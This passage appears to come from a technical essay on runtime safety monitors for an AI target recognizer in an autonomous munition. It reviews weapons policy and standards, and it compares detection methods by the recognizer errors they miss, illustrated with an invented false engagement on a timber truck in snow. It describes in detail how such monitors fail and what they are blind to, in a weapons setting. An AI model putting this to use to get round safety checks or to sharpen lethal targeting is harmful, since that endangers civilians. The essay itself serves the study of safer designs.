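Under this rule, as under Littlewood and Rushby's argument about possibly perfect checkers, a learned monitor would earn no credit at all.

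A fuze designer can assume the worst about software because a mechanical lock sits beside it. Target identification has no equivalent lock, so assuming the worst about the monitor would leave the weapon depending on safeguards such as the approved area and the thermometer, or on an operator. This assumption is too pessimistic, since a monitor can catch errors, but it is sensible until someone has measured how many it catches.

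### What carries over to a monitor

A fuze senses launch, which is much the same in every season and country, but it senses nothing about the target. The numerical limits in MIL-STD-1316 apply only up to safe separation because they protect the people who store, carry and fire the munition. When the invented munition dives at the timber truck, its fuze arms and functions correctly. The standard sets no limit on how often such false engagements may happen, so its one-in-a-million figure does not apply to them.

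The rule most worth borrowing is in the draft of revision F, which requires the control and operation of safety features to be functionally isolated from the munition's other processes. Where that is technically impossible, anything that helps enable the safety features, including software, becomes part of the fuzing system and must meet the standard. The designers must also give the review authority their reasons and show that the weapon is still safe. If the same rule applied to the recognizer and the monitor, the recognizer's network would count as part of the monitor, because the monitor uses features that the network computes. The designers would then have to assure the whole network to the monitor's standard or build a separate network for the monitor.

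The board applies a similar rule to sensor data. Measurements from guidance sensors may pass through the guidance computer on their way to the fuze, but only if the computer does not modify them. If it does, the computer becomes safety-critical too. The board always prefers separate sensors. By the same logic, a monitor that must share the recognizer's camera should receive the raw frames, so that a fault in the recognizer's preprocessing cannot affect it.

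Each of the board's certificates covers one configuration in one application. Janow complains that some contractors and officials have told potential customers that a fuze certified for one use would automatically be certified for another. Similarly, a board's acceptance of a monitor for use in the desert should not be assumed to cover its use in a forest.

The review process is harder to transfer. Redington writes that each of the armed services' boards needs intimate knowledge of how a fuze works, with "no secret sauce". Engineers can explain why a fuze's lock opens, but they usually can't explain in the same detail why a large network gave a truck a score of 0.98, so a board would have to rely much more on tests.

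### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it would cover the invented munition.

The directive comes closest to requiring a monitor in its paragraph on engagement limits. Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints, consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

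To meet this requirement, a weapon has to detect when it has left its limits. A clock and a satellite receiver are enough to check the limits on time and area. Breaches of environmental constraints are harder to detect, and the paragraph does not specify what should detect them or what the detector may share with the recognizer.

If the munition's constraints include "no snow cover", the weapon should break off when it detects the white forest road. If the constraints don't mention snow, as the developers' written conditions didn't, the weapon is within its limits and the paragraph doesn't require it to stop. If the weapon misidentifies a truck inside the permitted area at the permitted time, it violates the commander's intentions, but it could detect that violation only by recognizing its own mistake.

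Asking the operator is the more promising half of the rule, but nothing triggers that request when the launcher score is high and the monitor flags no problem.

The directive also requires weapons to be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, but it sets no numerical limit comparable to those for fuzes. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for setting research priorities, including establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all of a weapon's non-AI elements. For AI, the parallel task is to turn the department's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy into testable requirements. One of those principles is that systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that does not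 behave as intended.

Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Reviewers could ask at either stage what the recognizer and the monitor share, although the directive does not require this. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. Patriot, the kind of system that shot down the Tornado, would probably be exempt, though it would still have to meet the directive's testing requirements.

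It is hard to know how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it has applied the directive and to which weapons.

### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

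The deadline was 3 September. On 24 July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for an update to the directive's definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what a new version would change. Anyone relying on the paragraph about terminating engagements should check that it is still in force.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which is close to what a monitor does. It does not require the monitoring to be independent of the system being monitored.

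Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a demanding standard for a recognizer, and it can conflict with controllability. A munition whose monitor grounds it in snow is controllable but, by this definition, not very robust, because it has stopped performing. If the update sets targets for robustness without counting false engagements separately, a programme could improve its robustness score by weakening the monitor.

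The memorandum also ordered the intelligence community and the National Security Agency to submit, within 120 days, standardized methods for testing AI, for publication "where appropriate". Those methods could require testers to count the cases in which a recognizer and its monitor fail together.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, concerned about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

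Congress may put some of these rules into law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would require methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, which in practice would make the operator the fail-safe.

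Two less prominent provisions might do more about shared blind spots. Weapons would have to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With both, an investigator could find cases where the recognizer was wrong and see what the monitor did in each. The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for testing these weapons in realistic conditions, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

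A separate provision, as recorded in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver of the directive. The notice would have to include the reasons for the waiver, the weapon it covers and its expected duration.

### A deterministic wrapper

The Pentagon's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems covers monitors more directly, in section 5.5.2. It describes runtime assurance, the approach behind the doer/checker pattern, as a deterministic wrapper around the autonomous function. It also allows machine learning in the part that detects anomalies. The limitations it lists do not include the monitor and the autonomous function failing together.

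"Deterministic" means that the same input always produces the same output, which helps in testing because engineers can repeat a failure and study it. But determinism doesn't make the output correct or prevent the wrapper from failing together with the component inside it. A trained network with fixed internal numbers is normally deterministic too.

Suppose the wrapper blocks any engagement in which an anomaly score exceeds 0.6. The rule is deterministic, and a programmer could quickly prove that the code follows it. If a network trained on the dry-season images produces the score, the timber truck in snow might get 0.2, and the wrapper would then permit the attack every time.

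The guidebook is right to allow learning in anomaly detection, but a team then needs to support the rule with analysis and the score with tests on the recognizer's errors. Treating the guidebook's limitations as a checklist would not prompt a team to do both.

### Civil AI standards and the British directive

Civil standards cover redundancy, diversity and supervision in more depth, although they weren't written for weapons. The most general is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI from the two main international standards bodies. It describes supervision functions that keep an AI component within safe limits, and it discusses redundancy, combinations of several models, and diversity. Technical reports can't set requirements, but the report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can.

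ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for road vehicles, builds on two older car standards. One covers faults, and the other covers performance insufficiencies, such as the one the missing snow images caused. The specification treats redundancy and monitoring as design measures to use alongside better data and testing. This approach suits the munition because neither more images nor a better monitor would be enough alone.

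The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more formal material in late 2025. In the guidance, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether a model's inputs stay within the limits and the distribution for which its performance holds. EASA also suggests real-time monitoring with a conventional backup where some risk remains, though such a backup is easier to find for flying an aircraft than for identifying a truck.

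These three documents allow a learned supervisor, but its designer then has to justify it too. For a weapon, the justification would have to include evidence from the conditions in which the recognizer fails.

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to weapons. Its first part is a directive, so the Ministry of Defence and its staff must follow it. The policy mainly covers who is responsible for an AI system and what evidence they need that the system is dependable. It applies to all defence AI and is not a design standard for a recognizer and monitor.

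### Which rules bind

| Document | Who must follow it | Weapons covered | Independence of a safety component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIL-STD-1316** | US fuze programmes | Fuzes only | Required |
| **Directive 3000.09** | The Pentagon | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No specific rule |
| **2025 test guidebook** | Nobody, as it is guidance | Autonomous systems | Shared failure not among the limitations |
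| **ISO/IEC TR 5469** | Nobody | None specifically | Discussed |
| **ISO/PAS 8800** | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | None, as it is for road vehicles | Discussed |
| **EASA guidance** | Nobody, as it is guidance | None, as it is for civil aviation | Monitoring and backups discussed |
| **JSP 936** | The UK Ministry of Defence | Military AI, including weapons | A matter for each project's evidence |

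Even the binding rules allow exceptions. Army fuzes need a certificate from the board before initial production and again before fielding, but the board's flow chart lets the official in charge of a programme proceed without one.

The Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets are softer rules and so are easier to neglect. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which are for identifying targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The director of the review pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.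 In February, the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

A buyer who wants an independent monitor therefore has to ask for one in the contract. The isolation rule for fuzes is a good model for the wording. The supplier would keep the monitor separate from the recognizer, or list every shared item, justify it, and assure it to the monitor's standard. The contract should also require a count of joint failures in each validated condition, because a supplier could satisfy the isolation clause with two separate networks that were both trained without any data from snow.

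## Choosing what the monitor measures

A contract can require a separate monitor, but the monitor's designers still have to decide what it should measure. The correct label isn't available in flight, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists signs that engineers use, including disagreement with another sensor, physically implausible results, labels that change from frame to frame, and unusual values inside the network. The monitor misses any error that doesn't produce the chosen sign.

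### Confidence scores

The cheapest monitor blocks an engagement when the recognizer's highest softmax score is too low. In the munition this would add nothing, since the control logic already requires a launcher score of 0.9. Variants process the same outputs differently. Temperature scaling divides every output by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

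With $T = 3$, the outputs 5, 1 and 0 give a launcher score of 0.69 instead of 0.98. Another variant calculates the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the scores are spread over several classes.

Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It gave about 4,000 of them a score above 0.95 for some digit. With $T = 3$ and a threshold of 0.6, they could reject much of the clothing and still accept the digits. But they had the clothing pictures available when they looked for a good setting, and they admit that using only one kind of unfamiliar image is poor practice.

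A low confidence score means that the network can't decide between its classes, which is different from the object belonging to none of them. Li and colleagues found that photographs containing several objects got low confidence although they were familiar, while striped textures from outside the training classes got the same confidence as ordinary images. They tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

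These methods take everything from the recognizer's output, so they permit any error the recognizer makes confidently. The timber truck in snow is one.

### Distance from familiar features

The munition's monitor compares the recognizer's internal features with those of the training images. A standard way to do this is the Mahalanobis distance. For each class $c$, engineers calculate the average feature list $\mu_c$ over the training images. They also calculate a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new object with features $z$, the monitor computes

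$$d^2 = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

and blocks the engagement if $d$ is above a threshold. If the features vary independently, the formula is simple: subtract the class average from each feature, divide by that feature's standard deviation, square the results and add them up.

Suppose the recognizer has only two features, one for parallel warm bars and one for engine heat. Launchers average 8 and 6, other vehicles average 2 and 5, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2 for both classes. The timber truck in snow has features of 7.5 and 7. Its squared distance from the launchers is

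$$\left(\frac{7.5-8}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{7-6}{2}\right)^2 = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$$

so $d$ is about 0.7. Here are the results for three objects that the recognizer labels "launcher", with a threshold of 3.

| Object | Bars | Engine heat | Distance from launchers | Distance from other vehicles | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timber truck in snow** | 7.5 | 7 | 0.7 | 5.6 | Permits |
| **Launcher in snow** | 11.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 9.6 | Blocks |
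| **Heated greenhouse** | 11 | 13 | 4.6 | 9.8 | Blocks |

The monitor blocks the attack on the greenhouse. But it also blocks an attack on a real launcher, whose tubes stand out against the snow more than they did in any training image, and it permits the attack on the timber truck.

If the network had learned a third feature, for the cut ends of logs, that feature would solve the problem. If launchers averaged 0 on that feature with a standard deviation of 1, and the truck scored 6, the squared distance would rise by 36 and the monitor would block.

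Even if a network has a feature that distinguishes the truck from a launcher, its other features may hide the difference. Suppose it had 256 independent features, each following a bell curve. An ordinary launcher's squared distance would average about 256, and a threshold that accepted 99% of launchers would be about 311. The truck's extra 36 would raise its average to only about 292, so the monitor would usually accept it.

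Li and colleagues measured this effect with the AUROC, the figure that was 0.537 in their test with dogs. The AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unusualness score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those features, and the best features for one set of images made detection worse on others.

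The nearest-neighbour method stores the features of the training images, scales each list to length one, and measures the distance from a new object to its closest neighbour or, say, its tenth closest. It doesn't assume that the features follow bell curves. The truck in snow would still have launchers as neighbours. The scaling also removes the overall strength of the features, so a faint object with features of 4 and 3 ends up at the same point as a launcher with 8 and 6.

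### Activation patterns and ranges

Other monitors check the network's neurons, the units that calculate its internal numbers. Cheng and colleagues describe two versions. One records which neurons are on (above zero) for each training image, and blocks any object whose pattern isn't in the record or close to it. The other records each neuron's lowest and highest values across the training images, and blocks an object if any neuron's value falls outside its range.

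On/off patterns and ranges are both fast to check, but they discard information. The on/off pattern is the same for a weak signal and a strong one. Each range covers only one value, so an object with a very unusual combination of individually normal values passes. Engineers can reduce that problem by sorting the training images into clusters and giving each cluster its own ranges. The timber truck would pass either way, because its values are ordinary for a launcher.

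Engineers can sometimes prove that a network's last layers never produce a dangerous output while the neurons stay within their ranges, and a range monitor then checks that the neurons are in range. For a car, a dangerous output might be a sharp turn on a straight road. A recognizer has no output that can be ruled out this way, because "launcher" is correct for some values within the ranges, and nobody can say which of those values might come from a timber truck.

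### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder takes nothing from the recognizer. It is a separate network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Engineers train it only on familiar images, and the monitor blocks an engagement if the squared difference between the original $x$ and the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$ is too large:

$$\text{error} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

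This monitor permits anything whose image it can reconstruct well. An autoencoder that learned to reconstruct hot engines and parallel warm bars from images of the dry-season launchers could probably do the same for a timber truck in snow, at least if it processed only the truck and not the snow around it.

Density models instead estimate how probable an image is. Li and colleagues show that a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. In their example, which uses single numbers instead of images, familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar numbers treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, treats larger numbers as more unusual and has an AUROC of 0.92. A density model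 has no information about what unfamiliar inputs look like, so making it more accurate doesn't necessarily improve detection.

### An unusual input or a wrong answer

All of these methods except the confidence scores try to measure how unusual an input is. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars to explain why that isn't enough. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector was meant for. A rare European sign is within them, but the training images contain too few examples. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers set up the training. A sign missed for this reason may not look unusual, so a monitor for unusual inputs could miss it too. In the invented figures for the munition, such mistakes account for the recognizer's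 entire 0.2% error rate in ordinary encounters.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for judging monitors by the errors they stop. They started with three collections of small images: two of everyday objects and animals, and one of house numbers. They combined each collection with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network. Using two networks gave them 54 test cases.

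They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every unusual image and accepts every familiar one. Even when the unusual images came from new classes, which the network can't label correctly, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the unusual images were altered or adversarial.

The 7% depends heavily on how many unusual images are in the test. Suppose a network is right on 95% of 10,000 familiar images and wrong on all of 10,000 new ones. A perfect OOD detector misses the 500 errors on familiar images, which are about 5% of all errors. With only 1,000 new images, those 500 would be a third of all errors. A munition that rarely encounters anything new could therefore have a perfect OOD detector and still make most of the false engagements it would have made without one.

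Even a detector that identifies altered images perfectly will reject some of the network's correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of their images, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each error.

They then compared six real monitors, including confidence scores, Mahalanobis distance and neuron ranges. The ranking changed when they scored the monitors on errors caught instead of unusual images caught. The neuron-range monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at detecting unusual images.

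The paper also describes a simple way to improve a monitor, which is to fit it only to training images the network gets right. Engineers usually fit the monitor to all the training images, so it treats some errors as normal. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors the range monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at 68%. This would make no difference to the munition in snow, since no training image showed snow.

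### What later tests found

Guérin also co-wrote a follow-up on landing aircraft, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). It argues that a system needs separate monitors for its operating conditions, its input and the network's behaviour. The researchers tested one of each with a network that finds runways in simulated images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft was on a normal approach. The second compared image statistics, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third checked the ranges of the network's internal values.

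The network was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 test images. These are the results, converted into shares of the wrong and correct outputs.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft position** | 23% | 20% |
| **Image statistics** | 20% | 19% |
| **Internal ranges** | 20% | 8% |
| **All three** | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, but that they reject too many correct outputs for a safety-critical system. The table supports the harsher view that only the internal ranges carried much information about errors on these images. A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal numbers in both columns, and the other two monitors are close to that.

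The result reversed on degraded images. Under the strongest random noise, the monitor using image statistics rejected every image, which was sensible because the network was wrong on 82% of them. The monitor using internal ranges rejected only 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones, which is much worse than chance. The noise had apparently corrupted the features this monitor depended on. The image-statistics monitor also did poorly under medium frosted-glass blur, where it rejected only 16% of wrong outputs.

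General benchmarks for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection show little progress on new classes. *TriScore* (2026) tested its own method and several others on four image collections, treating some of each collection's classes as unknown. Averaged over the four, the plain softmax score had an AUROC of 0.834, *TriScore*'s method 0.835 and the nearest-neighbour method 0.849. With any of these three, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group (familiar or unfamiliar images) misclassified about half of the other. *TriScore* says this setting isn't the best argument for its method, but it is the setting closest to the case of a timber truck that resembles a launcher.

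*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that an object detector can either confidently label an unknown object as something it knows or ignore it. Only the first response can cause a false engagement, so a weapon designer using an object-detection benchmark should count only the unknown objects that the recognizer labels as targets.

Dropping OOD detection altogether would be a mistake, because engineers can grade monitors on errors only in conditions that somebody thought to test. Outside the validated conditions, nobody has good reason to trust a launcher label, even a correct one. Blocking a correct label there is still a false inhibition, but it may be acceptable. A designer can reasonably grade the monitor on errors within the validated conditions and use a separate OOD detector to recognize when the weapon has left them.

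### Results on radar images of targets

The closest published test to a weapon's monitor is in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), by American Navy and Air Force researchers. They used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from a moving radar. They trained recognizers on simulated images of ten types of target, with heavy random noise added, and then tested them on real images of the same ten types. The monitor applied the nearest-neighbour method to the recognizer's 256 internal features. Its threshold was meant to flag 1% of images like those in training, and it flagged between 1.3% and 1.6% of them.

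It flagged far more on 1,345 real images. The table gives results for four recognizers that differed only in their random starting points. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Recognizer | Accuracy | Errors flagged | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 69% | 47% | 23% |
| **B** | 80% | 47% | 26% |
| **C** | 81% | 23% | 14% |
| **D** | 87% | 56% | 29% |

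The monitor was somewhat informative, since it flagged errors about twice as often as correct labels. But a coverage of 23% to 56% is poor, and just retraining the same recognizer on the same data moved it across that range. The errors include cases where the recognizer confused one target with another, so the number of errors isn't the number of false engagements.

The monitor was even less useful on other images. On the simulated images without added noise, recognizer B was right more often on images the monitor flagged (92%) than on those it passed (83%). The monitor flagged similar shares of 114 real images taken from a steeper angle, 88% with recognizer A and 96% with recognizer D, but A was right on only 26% of the images and D on 81%. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this method is not a good proxy for whether the recognizer can do its job.

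The monitor flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise. This provides little evidence of how it would handle timber trucks, because the tests included no vehicle of a type missing from the training images.

Several other radar papers use the same vocabulary for a different task. In *GEPC* (2026), the familiar images are of empty sea and the "unknown" is a ship. *Benchmarking Suite for Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery Anomaly Detection (SARIAD) Algorithms* (2025) likewise treats a target as the anomaly. In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026), Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues trained an autoencoder on radar echoes from the sea and treated a large reconstruction error as a sign of a target. At the same false-alarm rate, the autoencoder detected more targets than the classical methods they compared it with.

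A detector that treats every ship as an anomaly is useful for finding targets, but that is the recognizer's job, not the monitor's. Such a detector can't distinguish a warship from a ferry, so a paper reporting a high detection rate for it provides no evidence that a monitor would stop a false engagement.

All of these studies used radar. Weather and time of day affect radar much less than thermal images, so the studies' rates should not be applied to the munition's camera. The thermal experiment by Safdar and colleagues did not test a monitor.

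### Training a monitor on failures

Engineers can collect cases in which the recognizer fails and train a second network to predict them, instead of measuring how unusual each input is. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) did this with a classifier's natural mistakes on everyday images. The new monitor had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.50 to 0.56 for the existing out-of-distribution (OOD) methods the paper tested. But the three training runs behind that average scored 0.96, 0.91 and 0.50, so one of the three monitors was no better than guessing.

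Natural mistakes are rare, so Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, produced failures by deliberately degrading images. They worked with 4,110 small photographs of German speed-limit signs, on which an existing classifier was 98% accurate. Their procedure had five main steps:

1. Choose the kinds of degradation. They picked haze, which blends each pixel with a fixed colour, and blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours.
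2. Apply five levels of each, in every combination. This gave 25 versions of the dataset, or 102,750 images.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each version.
4. Label every image with the result for its version: normal operation if accuracy was above 70%, reduced speed between 40% and 70%, and stop below 40%.
5. Train a new network to predict this label from the image alone.

The new network uses nothing from the classifier while the car is driving. It labeled 92% of test images correctly. Always choosing "normal" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 versions had that label.

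Two problems limit what the 92% shows. The labels describe a whole version of the dataset, not whether the classifier read a particular sign correctly. In a version where the classifier is 71% accurate, 29% of its answers are wrong, and a monitor that matched the labels perfectly would still report normal operation for all of them. The researchers also shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the same photograph could be in both, with different amounts of haze.

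More importantly, the test images contained only the two kinds of degradation used in training. The haze formula shows why others might get through. If $x$ is a pixel's original value, $C$ the haze colour and $\epsilon$ the amount of haze, the new value is

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

The difference between any two pixels shrinks to $1-\epsilon$ times its original size. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, a log that was 40 units brighter than the ground becomes 20 units brighter. A monitor trained on such images can learn that low contrast means danger. But snow raises the contrast in a thermal image, so the timber truck would look sharp and the monitor might well rate the image as excellent.

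Vardal and colleagues accept that real conditions need more kinds of degradation, and more realistic ones. But every combination requires its own version of the dataset, so five kinds at five levels would require 3,125 versions and nearly 13 million images. Developers also can't simulate a problem they haven't thought of. If the munition's developers had thought of simulating snow, they could have added it to the recognizer's training images too.

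Designers can also give the recognizer an extra class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then classified bottles and cans as "anything else", because they resemble cups, but it didn't do the same for hamsters and mice. Adding timber trucks in snow to such a class would probably protect their drivers, but it might do little to protect the driver of a trailer carrying pipes.

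A failure predictor can instead use a description of the scene. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained several simple models to predict when an object detector would overlook something, using the weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast of driving images. Two did no better than random guessing. When the researchers counted only dangerous errors, a neural network caught most of them but also wrongly rejected 77% of images. Their own monitor, which uses readable rules, wrongly rejected only 3% but caught none of the dangerous errors. They suggest that few were left to catch because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable.

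The errors in that experiment were overlooked objects, not wrong labels, but the limitation would be similar in a weapon. A launcher and a timber truck on the same snowy road appear in the same weather, light and contrast. A monitor that measures only these can ground the munition in snowy conditions, but it can't distinguish the launcher from the timber truck.

### Fixed plausibility checks

Fixed checks compare the recognizer's output with rules instead of learned patterns. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that divides the image into regions and records the sizes of the labelled objects that appeared in each region during training. It raises an alarm if a new object has an implausible size or position. Other checks compare successive frames and look for labels that flip or objects that vanish.

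These checks catch glitches, such as a "launcher" that appears for a tenth of a second or is as large as a house. They miss errors that are steady and plausible. The timber truck passes because it is the right size, it is on a road, and the recognizer labels it "launcher" in every frame. Comparing frames also takes time. If the camera takes 10 frames per second and the munition dives at 50 metres per second, it travels 25 metres while the monitor waits for five more frames.

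### Comparing the methods

Combining methods helps most when they use different information. Li and colleagues added confidence scores to Mahalanobis distances and improved detection with some networks and image sets but not others, which is unsurprising because both numbers come from the same features. A thermometer and a monitor of whole-image statistics would complement the munition's feature distance better, since either could react to the snow. Each monitor should be added only if tests show that it blocks wrong labels more often than correct ones in the conditions where the weapon will operate.

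The costs in the table are rough judgements, and they leave out testing.

| Method | Dependence on the recognizer | Typical blind spot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence score** | Complete: uses its output | Confident errors | Almost none |
| **Feature distance** | High: uses its internal features | New objects whose distinguishing features the network never learned | Low for Mahalanobis; more memory for nearest neighbour |
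| **Activation patterns or ranges** | High: uses its neurons | Familiar patterns at odd strengths, or odd mixtures of normal values | Low |
| **Autoencoder or density model** | None in operation, but often the same training images | New objects made of familiar parts | A second network to train and run |
| **Whole-image statistics** | None in operation, but often the same training images | A new object in an ordinary scene | Low, but can block nearly everything in new weather |
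| **Failure predictor** | Learns from its errors; some also use its features | Failures unlike the examples | Collecting or simulating failures, and repeating this after retraining |
| **Check on size or consistency** | Uses its labels and outlines | Steady, plausible errors | Low, but comparing frames causes delay |
| **Geofence or thermometer** | None | Anything the written limits allow | Low, but rules out some valid engagements |

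## Adding a different kind of sensor

A monitor that analyses the recognizer's thermal image cannot use anything the camera did not record. In snow, that image shows a hot engine, a long chassis and warm parallel bars, but not whether the bars are wood or steel. A sensor that responds to a different physical property might distinguish the two. Fuze designers follow the same reasoning when they make two locks sense different environments.

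### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | Measures | Degraded by | Possible sign that the bars are logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible-light camera** | Reflected light | Darkness, glare, fog, rain, snow, a dirty lens | Bark and colour, by day |
| **Thermal camera** | Heat radiation | Fog, heavy rain, objects as warm as their background | Cut ends, at close range |
| **Radar** | Distance, speed and strength of radio echoes | Heavy rain, wet snow, echoes that arrive by several paths | Weaker echo than steel |
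| **Laser ranging (lidar)** | Distance to many separate points | Fog, rain, falling snow, very dark surfaces | Uneven thickness, given enough points |

A thermal camera does not measure temperature directly. The heat a surface radiates per square metre is

$$M = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

where $T$ is its absolute temperature, $\sigma$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$, the emissivity, describes how well the material radiates. A surface at 0 °C with an emissivity of 0.95 radiates about as much as one at 12 °C with an emissivity of 0.80. Two different materials can therefore look the same. Rain tends to even out surface temperatures, and vehicles often fade into the background around sunrise and sunset.

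Radar and lidar send out their own signal and time the echo. The distance is $r = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time the echo takes to return, so an echo that returns after ten microseconds comes from 1.5 kilometres away. Radar also measures speed from the change in the echo's frequency. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) describes radar as more robust in bad weather than cameras or lidar, but limited to coarse shapes.

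Fog affects lidar twice, because the light has to travel out and back. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* comes with software that simulates sensor faults, and its fog model multiplies the returning light by

$$e^{-2\sigma_f r}, \qquad \sigma_f = \frac{3.912}{V}$$

where $V$ is the distance at which a person can just make out a dark object. At half that distance, only 2% of the light remains. The model is a simple way to grade severity, not a prediction of how far a particular lidar can measure. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) adds that the particles produce false echoes of their own and leave fewer points on real objects.

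Studies of cars often treat radar as almost immune to weather, but a car's radar only has to detect objects within a couple of hundred metres. Heavy rain can weaken the short radio waves that such radars use by around 10 decibels per kilometre. An echo from 200 metres away travels 400 metres through the rain and keeps about 40% of its strength, while an echo from one kilometre away keeps 1%. Designers of a munition that has to decide at the longer distance can't rely on these studies.

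### A radar monitor beside the thermal one

Suppose the munition's designers add a radar and train a second monitor on radar data that includes snow. Either monitor can block an attack. Steel tubes reflect radio waves much better than dry logs, so the second monitor blocks most attacks on timber trucks. It still misses 20% of the recognizer's errors, perhaps because some trucks carry steel pipes.

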